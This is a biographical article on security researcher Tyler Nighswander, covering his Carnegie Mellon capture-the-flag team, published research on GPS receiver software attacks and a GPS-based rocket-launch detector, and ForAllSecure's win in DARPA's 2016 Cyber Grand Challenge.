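# Tyler Nighswander: career in competitive hacking and automated vulnerability discovery

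## Carnegie Mellon, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning and DEF CON

Tyler Nighswander, known online as tylerni7, is an American security researcher who looks for software flaws by hand and with automated tools. He started out in student hacking contests and told the podcast Darknet Diaries in 2019 that he basically owed his job to them. He captained the competitive hacking team of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and he belonged to the team that won the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between bug-finding machines run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In 2025 he led the security company Theori's team to third place in a successor contest, DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

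### How the contests work

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner never intended, such as send out a private file. An exploit is the input that uses the flaw, or the small program that delivers that input. A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw.

Capture the flag contests (CTFs) exercise all of this on software that nobody outside the organising team has seen before. The organisers write deliberately vulnerable programs and hide secret strings, called flags, where only a successful attacker can read them. A team scores by submitting a flag, which shows that its exploit works. Ready-made hacking tools are little help because the programs are too new to appear on any list of known vulnerabilities. Often the players don't get the source code, so they have to work out what the compiled program does from its machine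 instructions, a skill called reverse engineering.

CTF contests have two main formats, which Ryan Goulden, then a co-leader of the Carnegie Mellon team, explained in *Meet the student hackers behind the 'Plaid Parliament of Pwning'* (Daub, 2013). In a "Jeopardy" contest, teams pick separate puzzles from a board, each worth a number of points. In an attack-defence contest, every team runs the same set of vulnerable services (programs that answer requests over a network, like a web or mail server), breaks into its rivals' copies and repairs its own. The best-known attack-defence contest is the DEF CON CTF, the annual final at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas.

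*Finals 2013 Rules* (2013), from the contest's organiser at the time, Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS), explains the scoring in the year Nighswander's team first won. Each round, every service on each team's server holds a new flag, a string that other teams try to steal. (The rules call these strings "tokens" and use "flags" to mean points.) A team that loses a flag through a service loses 19 points, which are split among the teams that stole it in that round. The organisers also check once a round that every service still answers properly. A team whose service fails the check loses 19 points, which go to the teams whose copies are up. A team that switches a service off to protect it therefore loses as many points as one that has its flag stolen.

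Suppose three teams, Red, Blue and Green, each start with 2,500 points and run one service, a message board. Its one bug is that a request for message number −1 returns the file that holds the flag.

| Round | What happens | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red finds the bug, patches its own copy and steals from both rivals | 2,538 | 2,481 | 2,481 |
| 2 | Blue finds the bug and patches too; Red and Blue both steal Green's flag and get 9 points each | 2,547 | 2,490 | 2,462 |
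| 3 | Green's hurried patch rejects every request, so nobody can steal from it, but it fails the check | 2,556 | 2,499 | 2,443 |

Two points are missing by the end because 19 doesn't divide evenly by two. The same thing happened on a larger scale in the real game. *A BS Analysis Based on Legit Data* (2014), a blog post by roptimus analysing the organisers' published scoring database, traced 7,628 of the game's 50,000 points to the organisers' own account. LegitBS admitted that a logic error had put them there.

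The example leaves out that using an exploit could reveal it to the victim. In 2013 the organisers gave each team recordings of its network traffic after a ten-minute delay, so a victim could find the exploit in the recording and use it against the other teams. Nighswander told Darknet Diaries that his team usually tried a new exploit on weaker opponents for perhaps half an hour before using it on the strong ones. The decision was harder when an exploit was ready just before the room closed for the night. If the team used it at once, rivals had all night to study it, but if the team waited until morning, it might be worthless because the other teams were also up in their hotel rooms looking for the same bug.

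### From a research group to a first title

Carnegie Mellon's hacking team, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), came out of the research group of David Brumley, a computer security professor there. "Pwning" is hacker slang for taking over a computer. Nighswander says one of the researchers wanted to play in a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, and Brumley first thought of finding him an outside team, then decided the group had enough security people to form its own. In *Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team Wins 7th DEF CON Capture the Flag Title* (2023), Carnegie Mellon University named Brian Pak and Andrew Wesie, who later started Theori, as PPP's founders. Pak was the first captain.

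Nighswander joined PPP in 2009, the year it formed, as an early recruit rather than a founder. He was an undergraduate, and the team needed more of them for CSAW, a student contest at New York University. He later earned degrees in physics and computer science, according to *Summer School 講師介紹*, the lecturer list for AIS3, a Taiwanese security summer school where he taught in 2015. In 2012, while still a student, he co-wrote a paper on attacks against GPS receivers.

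That first CSAW final had three problems, eight hours and no scoreboard. PPP won, to the players' surprise, and took home about $500 and a plaque. After that, the team entered nearly every contest. Nighswander estimates that PPP played twenty or thirty a year, roughly two thousand hours of practice, while most other teams played about three. Some of PPP's contests were obscure Korean ones that Pak found and translated for the rest of the team. At Codegate, a large contest in South Korea, PPP led for part of its first final but lost to a Swedish team in the last half hour. It returned the next year and won $20,000, which it saved for travel.

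He was captain from 2011 to 2013. A Carnegie Mellon University article describes him as captain at CSAW in his senior year, when 722 teams entered the online qualifying round and 15 reached the final in a New York gymnasium. This was probably the 2012 final, because PPP was defending three straight titles and Tkacik (2016), in *Carnegie Mellon's PPP Hacking Team Wins Eighth Straight NYU Cybersecurity Awareness Week*, put the streak at eight years by 2016. Nighswander described the event as one where "everyone stares at their laptops for 36 hours". Carnegie Mellon sent two teams of four, who flew in together and became rivals at the hotel. His team, PPP1, came first, and PPP2 came second. PPP2 included George Hotz, who was already famous for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager.

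PPP took longer to succeed at DEF CON. On its first attempt, it finished eleventh or twelfth in the qualifier, and only ten teams went through. Nighswander hadn't realised how many professionals skipped the smaller contests and entered only this one. When PPP did reach the final, it came about seventh. Nighswander recalls that a rival team fooled PPP at the event. PPP had spotted the rival installing a scheduled task that would keep sending out PPP's flags. The players listed the scheduled tasks on their server, saw a message that there were none, and relaxed. The rival had written that message into the file after the malicious command, with a control character between them that moved the cursor back to the start of the line, so the message covered the command on screen. PPP responded by sending the rival's flag-collecting server small compressed files that expanded to gigabytes when opened,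 and parts of the rival's system began to go down.

Fifth place followed, then second, when a team of about eighty people overtook PPP's eight or so in the last hour. (The sequence in the interview is a little too long for the calendar. A failed qualifier in 2010 leaves room for only two finals before 2013, and Nighswander himself called 2013 "year three or something" of DEF CON. Carnegie Mellon's list of the team's second places also starts only in 2015.)

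In 2013 LegitBS capped teams at eight players, which suited PPP. According to CTFtime (2013), a site that ranks CTF teams, PPP finished first of 414 teams in the qualifier, with 75 points to the runner-up's 70. In Las Vegas, teams discovered that the servers used ARM processors, the kind found in phones. Most players were used to the x86 chips in desktop computers, and Nighswander thought unfamiliar hardware tended to help PPP more than its rivals. PPP took the lead on the first day. LegitBS then hid the scores, and later the whole scoreboard.

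PPP won by a wide margin. roptimus counted about 800 more successful thefts by PPP than by the next most active team, raon_ASRT, and an average of 7.8 points per theft out of a possible 19. PPP was also one of only three teams to break every service. roptimus questions much of the rest of the scoring, including whether the organisers applied their own rules on which points a team could lose through which service, but still concludes that PPP won convincingly.

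It is harder to tell how much of this Nighswander did himself. He led the team, and under the 2013 rules only someone carrying the captain's token could make decisions for a team at the organisers' table. But the scoring data records thefts by team, not by player, and in the interview he nearly always says "we".

### Nine titles, and his part in them

PPP has won the DEF CON CTF a record nine times, in 2013, 2014, 2016, 2017, 2019, 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025 (Carnegie Mellon University, *Carnegie Mellon's Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight, Record Ninth Overall DEF CON*). It won the last four as part of Maple Mallard Magistrates (MMM), a joint team with Theori's The Duck and the University of British Columbia's Maple Bacon, which the Carnegie Mellon alumnus Robert Xiao leads. In 2021, that year's organisers, Order of the Overflow (2021), still listed PPP among the finalists under its own name.

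Lorenzo (2019) writes in *CMU's Plaid Parliament of Pwning Prepares for DefCon 27* that the organisers rebuilt the 2016 DEF CON final to resemble the Cyber Grand Challenge so that the winning machine could play against the human teams. By 2021 the contest also included "King of the Hill" services, where teams compete for the best solution to a task instead of stealing from one another.

Nighswander's speaker profile for the RSA Conference, a large industry meeting, credits him with nine DEF CON wins, which is the team's entire total. The evidence for individual years is uneven:

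- **2013, 2014, 2016 and 2017** are solid. AIS3 has him leading the 2013 team. Darknet Diaries published a team photograph from 2014 with him kneeling in the front row. In the interview he described winning the machine contest with a company in 2016 and then going straight on to win the CTF. For 2017 the source is the podcast's host, who credited him with four black badges, the DEF CON prize that carries free entry for life, and gave the four years.
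- **2019** is likely. The interview came out shortly before that year's final, and the host said that Nighswander would be playing.
- **2022 to 2025** rest on the RSA profile. Carnegie Mellon's reports on the 2023 and 2025 wins quote other players and don't mention him. He works at Theori, whose players make up a third of the alliance by team if not by headcount, so it would be no surprise if he took part.

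A win also means something different for an individual player now than it did in 2013, when eight people played and each got a badge. MMM also got eight badges in 2025, but about sixty people posed for the team photograph.

### Advice on building a team

After graduating, Nighswander briefly started a PhD in quantum computing, then returned to security at ForAllSecure, Brumley's company. He was working there when he gave the talk *Building a Competitive Hacking Team* (Nighswander, 2016) at Enigma, a security conference run by the computing association USENIX, on 27 January 2016. In the abstract, he promises guidance on building an effective team, with PPP as the model, and says he aims to make CTFs "more fun and friendly for everyone".

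According to the summary and chapter list in Class Central's *Building a Competitive Hacking Team*, a directory entry for the 21-minute recording, he advised teams to take an active part in contests, read writeups (the solutions that players publish afterwards) and bring together different kinds of people. He also said that CTFs are motivating partly because players know at once whether a flag is right. He then discussed how a team moves from qualifying rounds to the DEF CON final, and how attack-defence contests differ from Jeopardy ones.

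PPP's history best supports the first piece of advice. The team had no special training programme in its early years; Nighswander called it "trial by fire", with a contest on almost every weekend. Any student interested in security could join, and several of the first members had no other background in the subject. It's less clear how well the model would work elsewhere, because PPP had a professor's support and a new intake of Carnegie Mellon students every autumn, and few teams have either.

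### From players to organisers

In 2026 the MMM group switched from competing at DEF CON to running the contest. DEF CON announced them as the Benevolent Bureau of Birds, with a qualifying round on 22–24 May. Xiao and Jamie Polintan, also from the British Columbia side, led the bid, which won the group a fixed four-year term. The University of British Columbia described a team of more than 30 students and alumni who had to design everything from the vulnerable programs to the room layout.

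Blue Water, an alliance that had come second three years running, won the final in August. It scored 578,103 points to the runner-up's 454,797, Georgia Tech reported. The targets included the 1994 Netscape Navigator browser and a programming language made of bird emoji. The Birds also added a "rebate" to the scoring, which let a team that had lost a flag win back some of the points by finding the stolen flag in its recorded network traffic. Under the 2013 rules, reading the traffic had helped a team patch its services or copy an attack, but had not directly earned points.

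It is unknown whether Nighswander helped design any of this. Georgia Tech counts The Duck, Theori's team, as part of the organising group, but the published accounts name other people. In March, adamd and Zardus (2026) interviewed the Birds in *Chatting with NEW DEF CON CTF Organizers*. Their guests were Xiao and four others who go by Vie, Zaratec, Bluepichu and MountainRose.

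## Research with GPS signals

While he was captain of PPP, Nighswander also worked on the security of GPS receivers. *GPS Software Attacks* (2012), on which he was first author, showed that a false satellite signal could crash a receiver by triggering a bug in its software. The paper appeared that October at CCS, a large computer security conference. His co-authors were David Brumley, also of Carnegie Mellon, and Brent Ledvina, Jonathan Diamond and Robert Brumley of Coherent Navigation, a company in San Mateo, California.

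Ten years later, Nighswander built a free tool that uses GPS data to detect rocket launches. Both projects depend on how a receiver measures distance.

### How a receiver works out its position

About thirty GPS satellites orbit the Earth, each carrying an atomic clock. Each broadcasts its own code, a public pattern that repeats every millisecond. A receiver generates the same pattern and shifts its copy in time until it lines up with the signal. The size of the shift gives the signal's travel time, which the receiver multiplies by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite.

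The receiver's own clock is much worse than the satellites' clocks, and an error of one microsecond puts the distance wrong by 300 metres. The measured distance is therefore only a "pseudorange", and the receiver has to solve for its clock error along with its position. For a satellite at position $(x_i, y_i, z_i)$, the pseudorange is roughly

$$\rho_i = \sqrt{(x_i - x)^2 + (y_i - y)^2 + (z_i - z)^2} + c\,b$$

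where $x$, $y$ and $z$ are the receiver's coordinates, $b$ is its clock error and $c$ is the speed of light. There are four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

The receiver also needs the satellites' positions. Each satellite sends its orbit, corrections to its clock and the current week number in a navigation message, which is transmitted at 50 bits per second on the same radio signal. At that rate, the orbit data alone takes about 30 seconds to arrive. Military GPS signals are encrypted, but the civilian signal carried no authentication, so a receiver could not check that a message came from a satellite.

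Earlier research had focused on jamming, which drowns out the signal with noise, and spoofing, which imitates it. Humphreys, Ledvina and colleagues (2008) built a spoofer that copied the real signals and then gradually changed their timing, so that a receiver's computed position drifted away from the true one. The receiver's software still worked correctly, but it was processing false measurements.

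The 2012 team changed the contents of the navigation message instead. A receiver is a computer that reads this message with ordinary software, and the more expensive models also run a full operating system with a web server. Manufacturers had mostly not prepared that software for hostile input. CTF players look for this sort of weakness, but here the input arrived by radio.

### Three kinds of attack

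The first kind of attack sends a receiver data that its software can't handle. The clearest example involved the Trimble NetRS, a professional receiver that cost about $17,500. The team sent it a navigation message in which the size of a satellite's orbit was zero, as if the satellite were at the centre of the Earth. All the other receivers rejected this value. The NetRS accepted it, hit an error and restarted. It had saved the bad data to speed up its next start, so it hit the same error each time and kept restarting until someone reset it by hand.

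The team suspected a division by zero, because a receiver divides by the cube of the orbit's size to calculate the satellite's speed. They couldn't confirm this without the source code. The failure continued after the false signal stopped, whereas a jammer blocks a receiver only while it is transmitting.

The second kind of attack targets the operating system. The researchers identified the system on three receivers and gained full control of all three. Two were portable units that an attacker would need physical access to. The third was the NetRS, which they could take over through its network connection. Simple web searches turned up more than a dozen NetRS receivers on the public internet, where owners would not normally be expected to put them.

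In the third kind, the damage spreads to other systems that rely on GPS. An Arbiter clock for electricity substations accepted false dates that moved its calendar forward by almost 20 years at a time, and it could not be moved back. Neither several days without power nor reinstalling its software fixed it. A computer that takes the time from such a clock also gets the wrong date, and older programs can fail when the date passes the largest value they can store.

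### What the team tested and what it extrapolated

The experiments covered a small set of receivers, including handheld units for hikers, a navigation unit for private pilots, a chip from a drone, and the NetRS. The more expensive receivers tended to have more problems, possibly because they did more with the signal and so had more code that could fail.

To send the false messages, the team built a box that received the live satellite signals and produced altered copies closely aligned with them. The hardware cost about $2,500 and was partly derived from the 2008 spoofer, described in a paper co-written by Ledvina, who was on the company's side of the project. The 2012 paper doesn't specify who did which part of the work, and Nighswander's place as first author doesn't show which parts were his.

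The researchers ran all the tests over a cable, because broadcasting could have disrupted other people's receivers and broken US law. To connect the cable, they opened up the consumer receivers and soldered on connectors. The tests therefore showed how each receiver reacted to the false signal, but not how reliably an attacker could deliver that signal through the air. The researchers thought a range of up to 100 kilometres was feasible.

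"GPS Software Attacks" reports that a 45-second message could disable up to 30% of the stations in CORS, a US network of reference stations, and 20% of those in NTRIP, an internet system for sharing GPS corrections. A reference station is a receiver at a precisely known location, which it compares with the location it calculates from GPS. Other receivers use the difference to correct their own positions, sometimes to within centimetres.

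The team crashed a NetRS, then counted how many stations in each network used the same model, but did not disable either network. The share was about 30% on CORS. For NTRIP, they counted 1,126 of 3,963 stations and called this about 22%, although those numbers give 28%. These estimates assume that every NetRS had the same bug and was within reach of an attacker. The stations are too far apart for one transmitter with a 100-kilometre range to hit them all, so the percentages are better read as the share of stations that were probably vulnerable than as the result of a single broadcast.

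In tests, the team pushed the Arbiter clock's date to at least 2110. They calculated from the time each step takes that an attacker could reach the year 100,000 in about two days. To test corrections, they built their own small NTRIP system and confirmed that false data from the NetRS misled the receivers connected to it. They didn't try this on the public network.

### Defences and the practical risk

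Adding authentication to the civilian signal would take years, so Nighswander and his co-authors also proposed defences that could work sooner. Manufacturers could check incoming values, compare the date with an internal clock and make software updates automatic. Systems that depend on GPS could compare several independent sources.

The team also built a prototype alarm, the Electronic GPS Attack Detection System, around an inexpensive USB receiver. It compared the satellites' broadcast orbits with reference data from the US Coast Guard and raised a warning when a value differed by more than twice the largest gap in past records. This would catch the false orbit that crashed the NetRS, but not a traditional spoofer that changed only the signal's timing. A second device, which would rebroadcast a cleaned-up signal to nearby receivers, remained a proposal.

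According to Pauli (2012) in *Gaping holes found in GPS*, Nighswander said that nobody else had a device capable of these attacks, as far as the team knew. He said someone with the right skills could build one without great expense, but he found it hard to estimate how likely that was. He also said that Trimble was working with the researchers on a patch.

The subject got little attention for some years. In December 2017 the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for more resilient navigation, wrote in *GPS Software Attacks* that the 2012 paper was the only systematic treatment it could find. Later official advice is similar. NCCIC's *Improving the Operation and Development of Global Positioning System (GPS) Equipment*, a US Homeland Security guide, treats receivers as computers and separates false measurements from false data. It advises manufacturers to make software recover from endless loops,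 which the NetRS couldn't do. This close match doesn't establish that the paper influenced the guide.

Authentication is the long-term fix, but most satellite navigation receivers still did not support it in 2025, according to *Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025). The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026) reports that interference disrupted navigation on about 1,000 ships in the Persian Gulf and the Gulf of Oman in March 2026. But the laboratory describes jamming and spoofing, so the disruption isn't evidence that anyone has used the software attacks from 2012.

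### Detecting rockets with GPS

The second project started with a request from Jeffrey Lewis, a professor at the Middlebury Institute who hosts the *Arms Control Wonk* podcast. Lewis knew that rocket launches left traces in GPS data but not how to extract them, so he used the podcast's Slack channel to ask for help. Nighswander was sceptical until he read the research papers that Lewis linked to. The project took about two and a half years, off and on, though he said in Arms Control Wonk's *Detecting Missile Launches with Ionospheric Disturbances* (2022) that he had hoped it would be a weekend project.

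Nighswander wrote the first version of the tool. Mike Nute, who had just finished a PhD in statistics, joined when it already had what he called "a pretty strong skeleton" and began by documenting the code. On the tool's GitHub page, *Missile TID*, tylerni7 credits the two of them as the main authors and names three other contributors.

The tool, missile-tid, measures changes in the ionosphere, a region of the upper atmosphere where sunlight has knocked electrons loose from atoms. These electrons affect radio signals, and lower frequencies more than higher ones. The error they cause in a measured distance, in metres, is approximately

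$$\Delta = \frac{40.3 \times \text{TEC}}{f^2}$$

where $f$ is the frequency in hertz and TEC, the total electron content, is the number of electrons in a column one square metre across along the signal's path. Scientists count TEC in units of 10<sup>16</sup> electrons per square metre. One unit changes the apparent distance by about 16 centimetres on the main GPS frequency and 27 centimetres on the second. (The code arrives late, while the carrier wave underneath it shifts by the same amount in the opposite direction.) A station that records both frequencies can therefore work out the TEC from the difference between them. Surveyors use this difference to remove the ionosphere's effect from their positions, whereas missile-tid keeps it.

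A rocket changes the TEC in two ways. Water vapour in its exhaust reacts with charged oxygen atoms to form charged water molecules, which combine with free electrons and leave a hole in the ionosphere. Ozeki and Heki (2010), in *Ionospheric Holes made by Ballistic Missiles from North Korea*, measured such a hole after North Korea's launch of April 2009. At one Japanese station the TEC fell by about three units, starting five and a half minutes after launch, and took nearly half an hour to recover. By the formula above, that is a shift of about 30 centimetres between the two frequencies, on a path of more than 20,000 kilometres.

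The rocket also sends out a shock wave, which Nighswander compared to the ripples from a rock dropped into a pond. Electrons bunch together where the pressure is high and spread out where it is low. Scientists call this moving pattern a travelling ionospheric disturbance, the "TID" in the tool's name. In 2022 the tool mainly looked for these waves. The holes can be larger, but they are hard to detect automatically because sunlight and solar storms also change the TEC over a day.

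The processing takes several steps:

1. The tool collects recordings from fixed reference stations, typically one reading every 30 seconds on each frequency. For launches near North Korea it uses GEONET, a Japanese network of about 1,000 stations built to map the country and track movements of the ground.
2. It corrects for a gap in the recordings. A station can follow changes in the carrier wave very precisely, but whenever it locks on to a satellite it starts from an unknown whole number of wavelengths.
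3. It converts the difference between the frequencies into a TEC value and adjusts for the angle of the path. A signal that crosses the ionosphere at 60 degrees from vertical travels through about twice as much of it, so a reading of 20 units becomes 10.
4. It places each value on a map at the point where the signal's path crosses the ionosphere, treating the whole region as a thin shell about 300 kilometres up.
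5. It applies a filter that removes slow changes and keeps ripples in the range expected from a launch, then animates the result.

Each point lies partway along the line from a station to a satellite, so Japanese stations can observe the sky near North Korea. In the animation, the points form a map of Japan that shifts as the satellite moves.

### What the tool saw and what it missed

The tool first clearly detected a SpaceX launch from Vandenberg in California. The code includes a demonstration using a Falcon 9 launch from Vandenberg on 12 June 2019, which may be the same launch. The tool later detected a South Korean space launch, and Lewis made the project public after it clearly detected North Korea's Hwasong-17, an intercontinental missile. According to Carnegie Endowment's *North Korea's Kim Oversees ICBM Test, Vows More Nuclear Weapons* (2022), North Korea tested that missile on 18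 November 2022. PBS's *North Korea test-fires ballistic missile with range to strike entire U.S* reports that it climbed to about 6,000 kilometres, which is far above the ionosphere.

The tool also missed many launches. Early on, Nighswander used American data because it was easy to get, but US rockets usually fly out over the ocean, away from the stations. Intermediate-range missiles didn't show up either. He thought better processing or closer stations should reveal them, but he doubted that short-range missiles would ever appear, because they stay too low.

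Earlier work gives some reason to doubt the first part of that. In *Ionospheric disturbance by the North Korean missiles in 2017*, Hashimoto and Heki used the same Japanese network and found holes after two intercontinental missile tests but none after an intermediate-range one, even though the satellites were well placed. They suggested that its engine was too weak. But Bowden and Brown (2023), in *Numerical Modelling and GNSS Observations of Ionospheric Depletions*, used stations in the Chatham Islands and found a drop of up to 2.7 units after the launch of the very small Electron space rocket. So a small vehicle can leave a trace, at least when it flies to orbit. Neither result shows whether missile-tid could find an intermediate-range missile from its shock wave.

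Nighswander said that he and Nute had not invented the technique. Researchers had already detected launches this way, usually in data that was years old. The two of them added an open tool that anyone could run and that could work on recent data. Japan posted its recordings every hour in 2022, and Nighswander hoped to switch to a live feed and have a bot announce launches before Yonhap, the South Korean news agency.

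An automatic alarm would have to distinguish rockets from everything else that disturbs the ionosphere. *Travelling ionospheric disturbance over California mid 2000* describes a wave that crossed more than 130 stations about 15 minutes after a Minuteman-II missile launch. The wave appeared to be moving towards the launch site, which cast doubt on the missile as its cause despite the timing. That apparent direction depended on treating the ionosphere as a single layer, as missile-tid does. Nighswander had noticed that this simplification made a rocket's track on the map bend towards Japan as the rocket climbed. He thought that combining several viewing angles might recover the rocket's real path. Ozeki and Heki had already done a simple version of this for the 2009 launch, using two satellites to estimate that the hole was about 265 kilometres up.

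Extending the tool to other countries required finding stations that shared their data. A South Korean source the project had once used went offline. An Iranian agency never answered his emails, and Chinese researchers replied that their GPS data was a state secret.

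## ForAllSecure and the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

According to AIS3, by 2015 Nighswander had left his doctoral programme and was working full-time at ForAllSecure on its entry for DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC). The company was a Carnegie Mellon spin-off, and the university's *CMU Professor To Compete in Computer Vs. Computer Hacking* names David Brumley, Thanassis Avgerinos and Alex Rebert as its founders. Each CGC entrant had to build a cyber reasoning system (CRS), a program that finds, proves and patches software vulnerabilities without human help.

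ForAllSecure had a head start because its founders had already helped build Mayhem. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, by Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues, presents it as a system that provides a working exploit with every bug it reports. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes a study that ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs at 28 cents each, but only 250 exploits that would give an attacker a command prompt.

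The contest also required patches and rewarded quantity. In ForAllSecure's 2020 podcast episode *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, Nighswander recalled that the team adapted its existing code and wrote a lot more, because researchers had developed the original mainly to publish papers.

### Why compiled programs are hard to analyse

DARPA supplied the contest programs only in compiled form. A programmer might write "if the message is longer than 16 characters, reject it", which the compiler turns into a few machine instructions that load a number from memory, compare it with 16 and jump elsewhere depending on the result. Compiling removes the variable names and comments, and usually any record of where one variable ends and the next begins, so sixteen characters of text look the same as four numbers. An analysis tool also has to work out where the program can go next, which is difficult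 when the program calculates a jump's destination as it runs.

ForAllSecure built on Carnegie Mellon's free Binary Analysis Platform, which translates machine instructions into a simpler language that other tools can analyse. Repairing a compiled program is awkward because inserting one instruction moves everything after it, and other parts of the program may still refer to the old addresses.

### Finding a bug and proving it

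Mayhem looked for bugs mainly through fuzzing and symbolic execution. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to see which make it crash. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that make the program follow a chosen path.

Suppose a program reads a message whose first four bytes form a number, $n$. It computes $3n + 7$. If the result is 1,000,000,000, it copies the rest of the message into a 16-byte space in memory without checking its length. Otherwise it prints an error and stops.

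Only one of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of $n$ passes the check. A fuzzer trying 1,000 random values a second would need about 50 days on average to hit it. Trying large constants copied from the program wouldn't help either, because the constant in the code isn't the number the message must contain.

Symbolic execution runs the program with $n$ left unknown. At the check, it records the condition for each branch, and for the branch that leads to the copying code the condition is

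$$3n + 7 = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

A solver returns $n = 333{,}333{,}331$ almost at once. A fuzzer can then keep those four bytes fixed and vary the rest of the message. It will soon try a message long enough to overrun the 16-byte space and crash the program.

Symbolic execution isn't enough on its own because the number of paths through a program grows too fast. Thirty independent yes-or-no checks in a row give more than a billion paths, each with its own set of conditions. Cha and colleagues said that managing these paths without running out of memory was one of their two main technical problems.

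According to ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software*, the company spent much of its two years of preparation on the symbolic executor, but fuzzing made 67% of the final discoveries in the contest and symbolic execution made 33%. Brumley adds that these percentages understate the symbolic executor's contribution, because it often reached a promising part of the code before the fuzzer took over.

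A proof of vulnerability (POV) is an input that shows a bug is real by triggering it. A crash was enough in the qualifying round, but in the final a POV had to control the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, and one other register (a small store inside the processor). In the example, the memory beyond the 16-byte space might hold the address where the program will continue after the copy. A long message overwrites that address, so the system has to work out which bytes of the message land there and set them to a chosen value.

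Mayhem made two kinds of patch. General hardening added protections whether or not Mayhem had found a bug, such as a secret value beside the stored address that reveals an overrun if it changes. A specific patch fixed a known bug, in this case by adding the missing length check. Mayhem generated test inputs as soon as a program arrived, then replayed them on each patched version to check whether it still gave the right answers and how much slower it ran.

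### The contest and when to patch

More than 100 teams registered. In the qualifying round in June 2015, 28 of them had 24 hours to attack and repair 131 programs, and together found flaws in at least 99, according to LegitBS's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016). Seven teams qualified, ranging from two people at the University of Idaho to engineers from the defence contractor Raytheon.

The final took place in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. DARPA had written new programs for it, along with a simplified operating system called DECREE, so existing tools would not work without changes. Some of the programs were more than toy examples. Communications of the ACM reports that one machine proved the presence of a version of a notoriously difficult bug from the mail program Sendmail. The seven computers stood on a stage with no outside network connection, and a robot arm carried data out on Blu-ray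 discs.

The game lasted 96 rounds of five minutes, usually with 15 sets of programs in play. fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, pieced together the scoring from DARPA's documents, and an account by the rival team Shellphish later confirmed it. For each set of programs, a machine's score in a round was

$$100 \times A \times S \times E$$

Here $A$, for availability, runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a patch breaks the program or slows it too much. $S$, for security, is 2 if no rival's exploit works and 1 if any does. $E$, for evaluation, rises from 1 to 2 with the share of rivals that the machine exploits.

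Patching a program took it offline for the next round, so it scored nothing in that round. Suppose a machine has no exploit of its own for a program. If no rival has one either, the unpatched program scores 200 points a round, and patching it only loses 200 points. If a rival is exploiting it, the unpatched program scores 100 a round. With a working patch, it scores nothing for one round and up to 200 in each round after that, so it can make up the lost points by the end of the second round.

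Mayhem therefore had to estimate which programs rivals would exploit. Rebert, the team captain, explained that if Mayhem found a bug within seconds, other machines would probably find it too, so a patch was worthwhile. Mayhem also sent rivals inputs that crashed their programs, even when it had no working exploit, to try to make them waste a round on patching.

DARPA gave every patch to all the competitors, who could copy a good one or search a bad one for the vulnerability it had left.

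### A win despite a breakdown

| System | Team | Score | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | 270,042 | $2 million |
| Xandra | TECHx (GrammaTech and University of Virginia) | 262,036 | $1 million |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish (University of California, Santa Barbara) | 254,452 | $750,000 |
| Rubeus | Deep Red (Raytheon) | 251,759 | – |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu (Berkeley, Syracuse and Cyberhaven) | 247,534 | – |
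| Jima | CSDS (University of Idaho) | 246,437 | – |
| Crspy | disekt (University of Georgia) | 236,248 | – |

Mayhem won even though it stopped playing partway through. Nighswander and his teammates noticed that it had sent no network traffic for a round, which puzzled them because it had always sent some, if only to confuse the other machines. It sent none in the next rounds either. They asked DARPA to let them reboot it, but DARPA refused because the rules barred human intervention. They could check only its power use and temperature, which suggested that it was still working hard on something.

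The audience was watching a replay of the earlier rounds, so Rebert had to give cheerful interviews about a lead the team thought it had already lost. Nighswander said they handed out their Mayhem T-shirts while they still appeared to be winning.

The team never established the cause. Officials told them that Mayhem was submitting data for rounds that had already ended. Nighswander thought a failing disk might have slowed Mayhem's main database until a backlog built up. His teammate Ned Williamson suspected a fault that appeared only after many hours, since the team had never tested a game that long.

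fuzyll calculated that a system that did nothing at all would have scored 258,500, enough for third place. That figure may be too high. Some exploits failed only because every real opponent had patched, and they might have worked on an idle machine. It would take about 40 such cases, at 100 points each, to drop the idle machine below Mechanical Phish.

The round-by-round scores also show that Mayhem gained its whole advantage over the imaginary idle system in the first 38 rounds, when it often earned around 3,000 points a round against the idle system's 2,400 or 2,500. It never outscored the idle system in a round after that, but there were few successful exploits, so unpatched programs lost little and Mayhem kept its lead. The win is good evidence that Mayhem could find and use bugs quickly. It is much weaker evidence about whether the machines' patches were worth deploying, since most entrants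 would have done better by leaving everything alone.

No known first-hand account describes which parts of Mayhem Nighswander built. He is one of eight people in the winning team's photograph in Carnegie Mellon University's *Protecting the World's Software*, and *The Mayhem Cyber Reasoning System* (2018) lists him as one of its seven authors. In the podcast, Williamson says that he worked on turning Mayhem's output into usable exploits, while Nighswander mostly says "we". Nighswander also says that the contest took up about 80% of the team's time for two years.

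### Against human teams

Mayhem joined the human teams in the DEF CON final the next day. Mike Walker, who ran the CGC, expected it to do badly, saying that any finish "save last place would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016).

Mayhem came last of 15 teams with 72,047 points, only 1,321 behind the team above it. Nighswander played against it for PPP, which won with 113,555. Brumley says Mayhem was ahead of some human teams for two of the three days.

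In ForAllSecure's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, another 2020 episode, Nighswander said the CGC machine contest had roughly 100 programs, mostly of easy or medium difficulty, while DEF CON had a dozen or fewer very hard ones.

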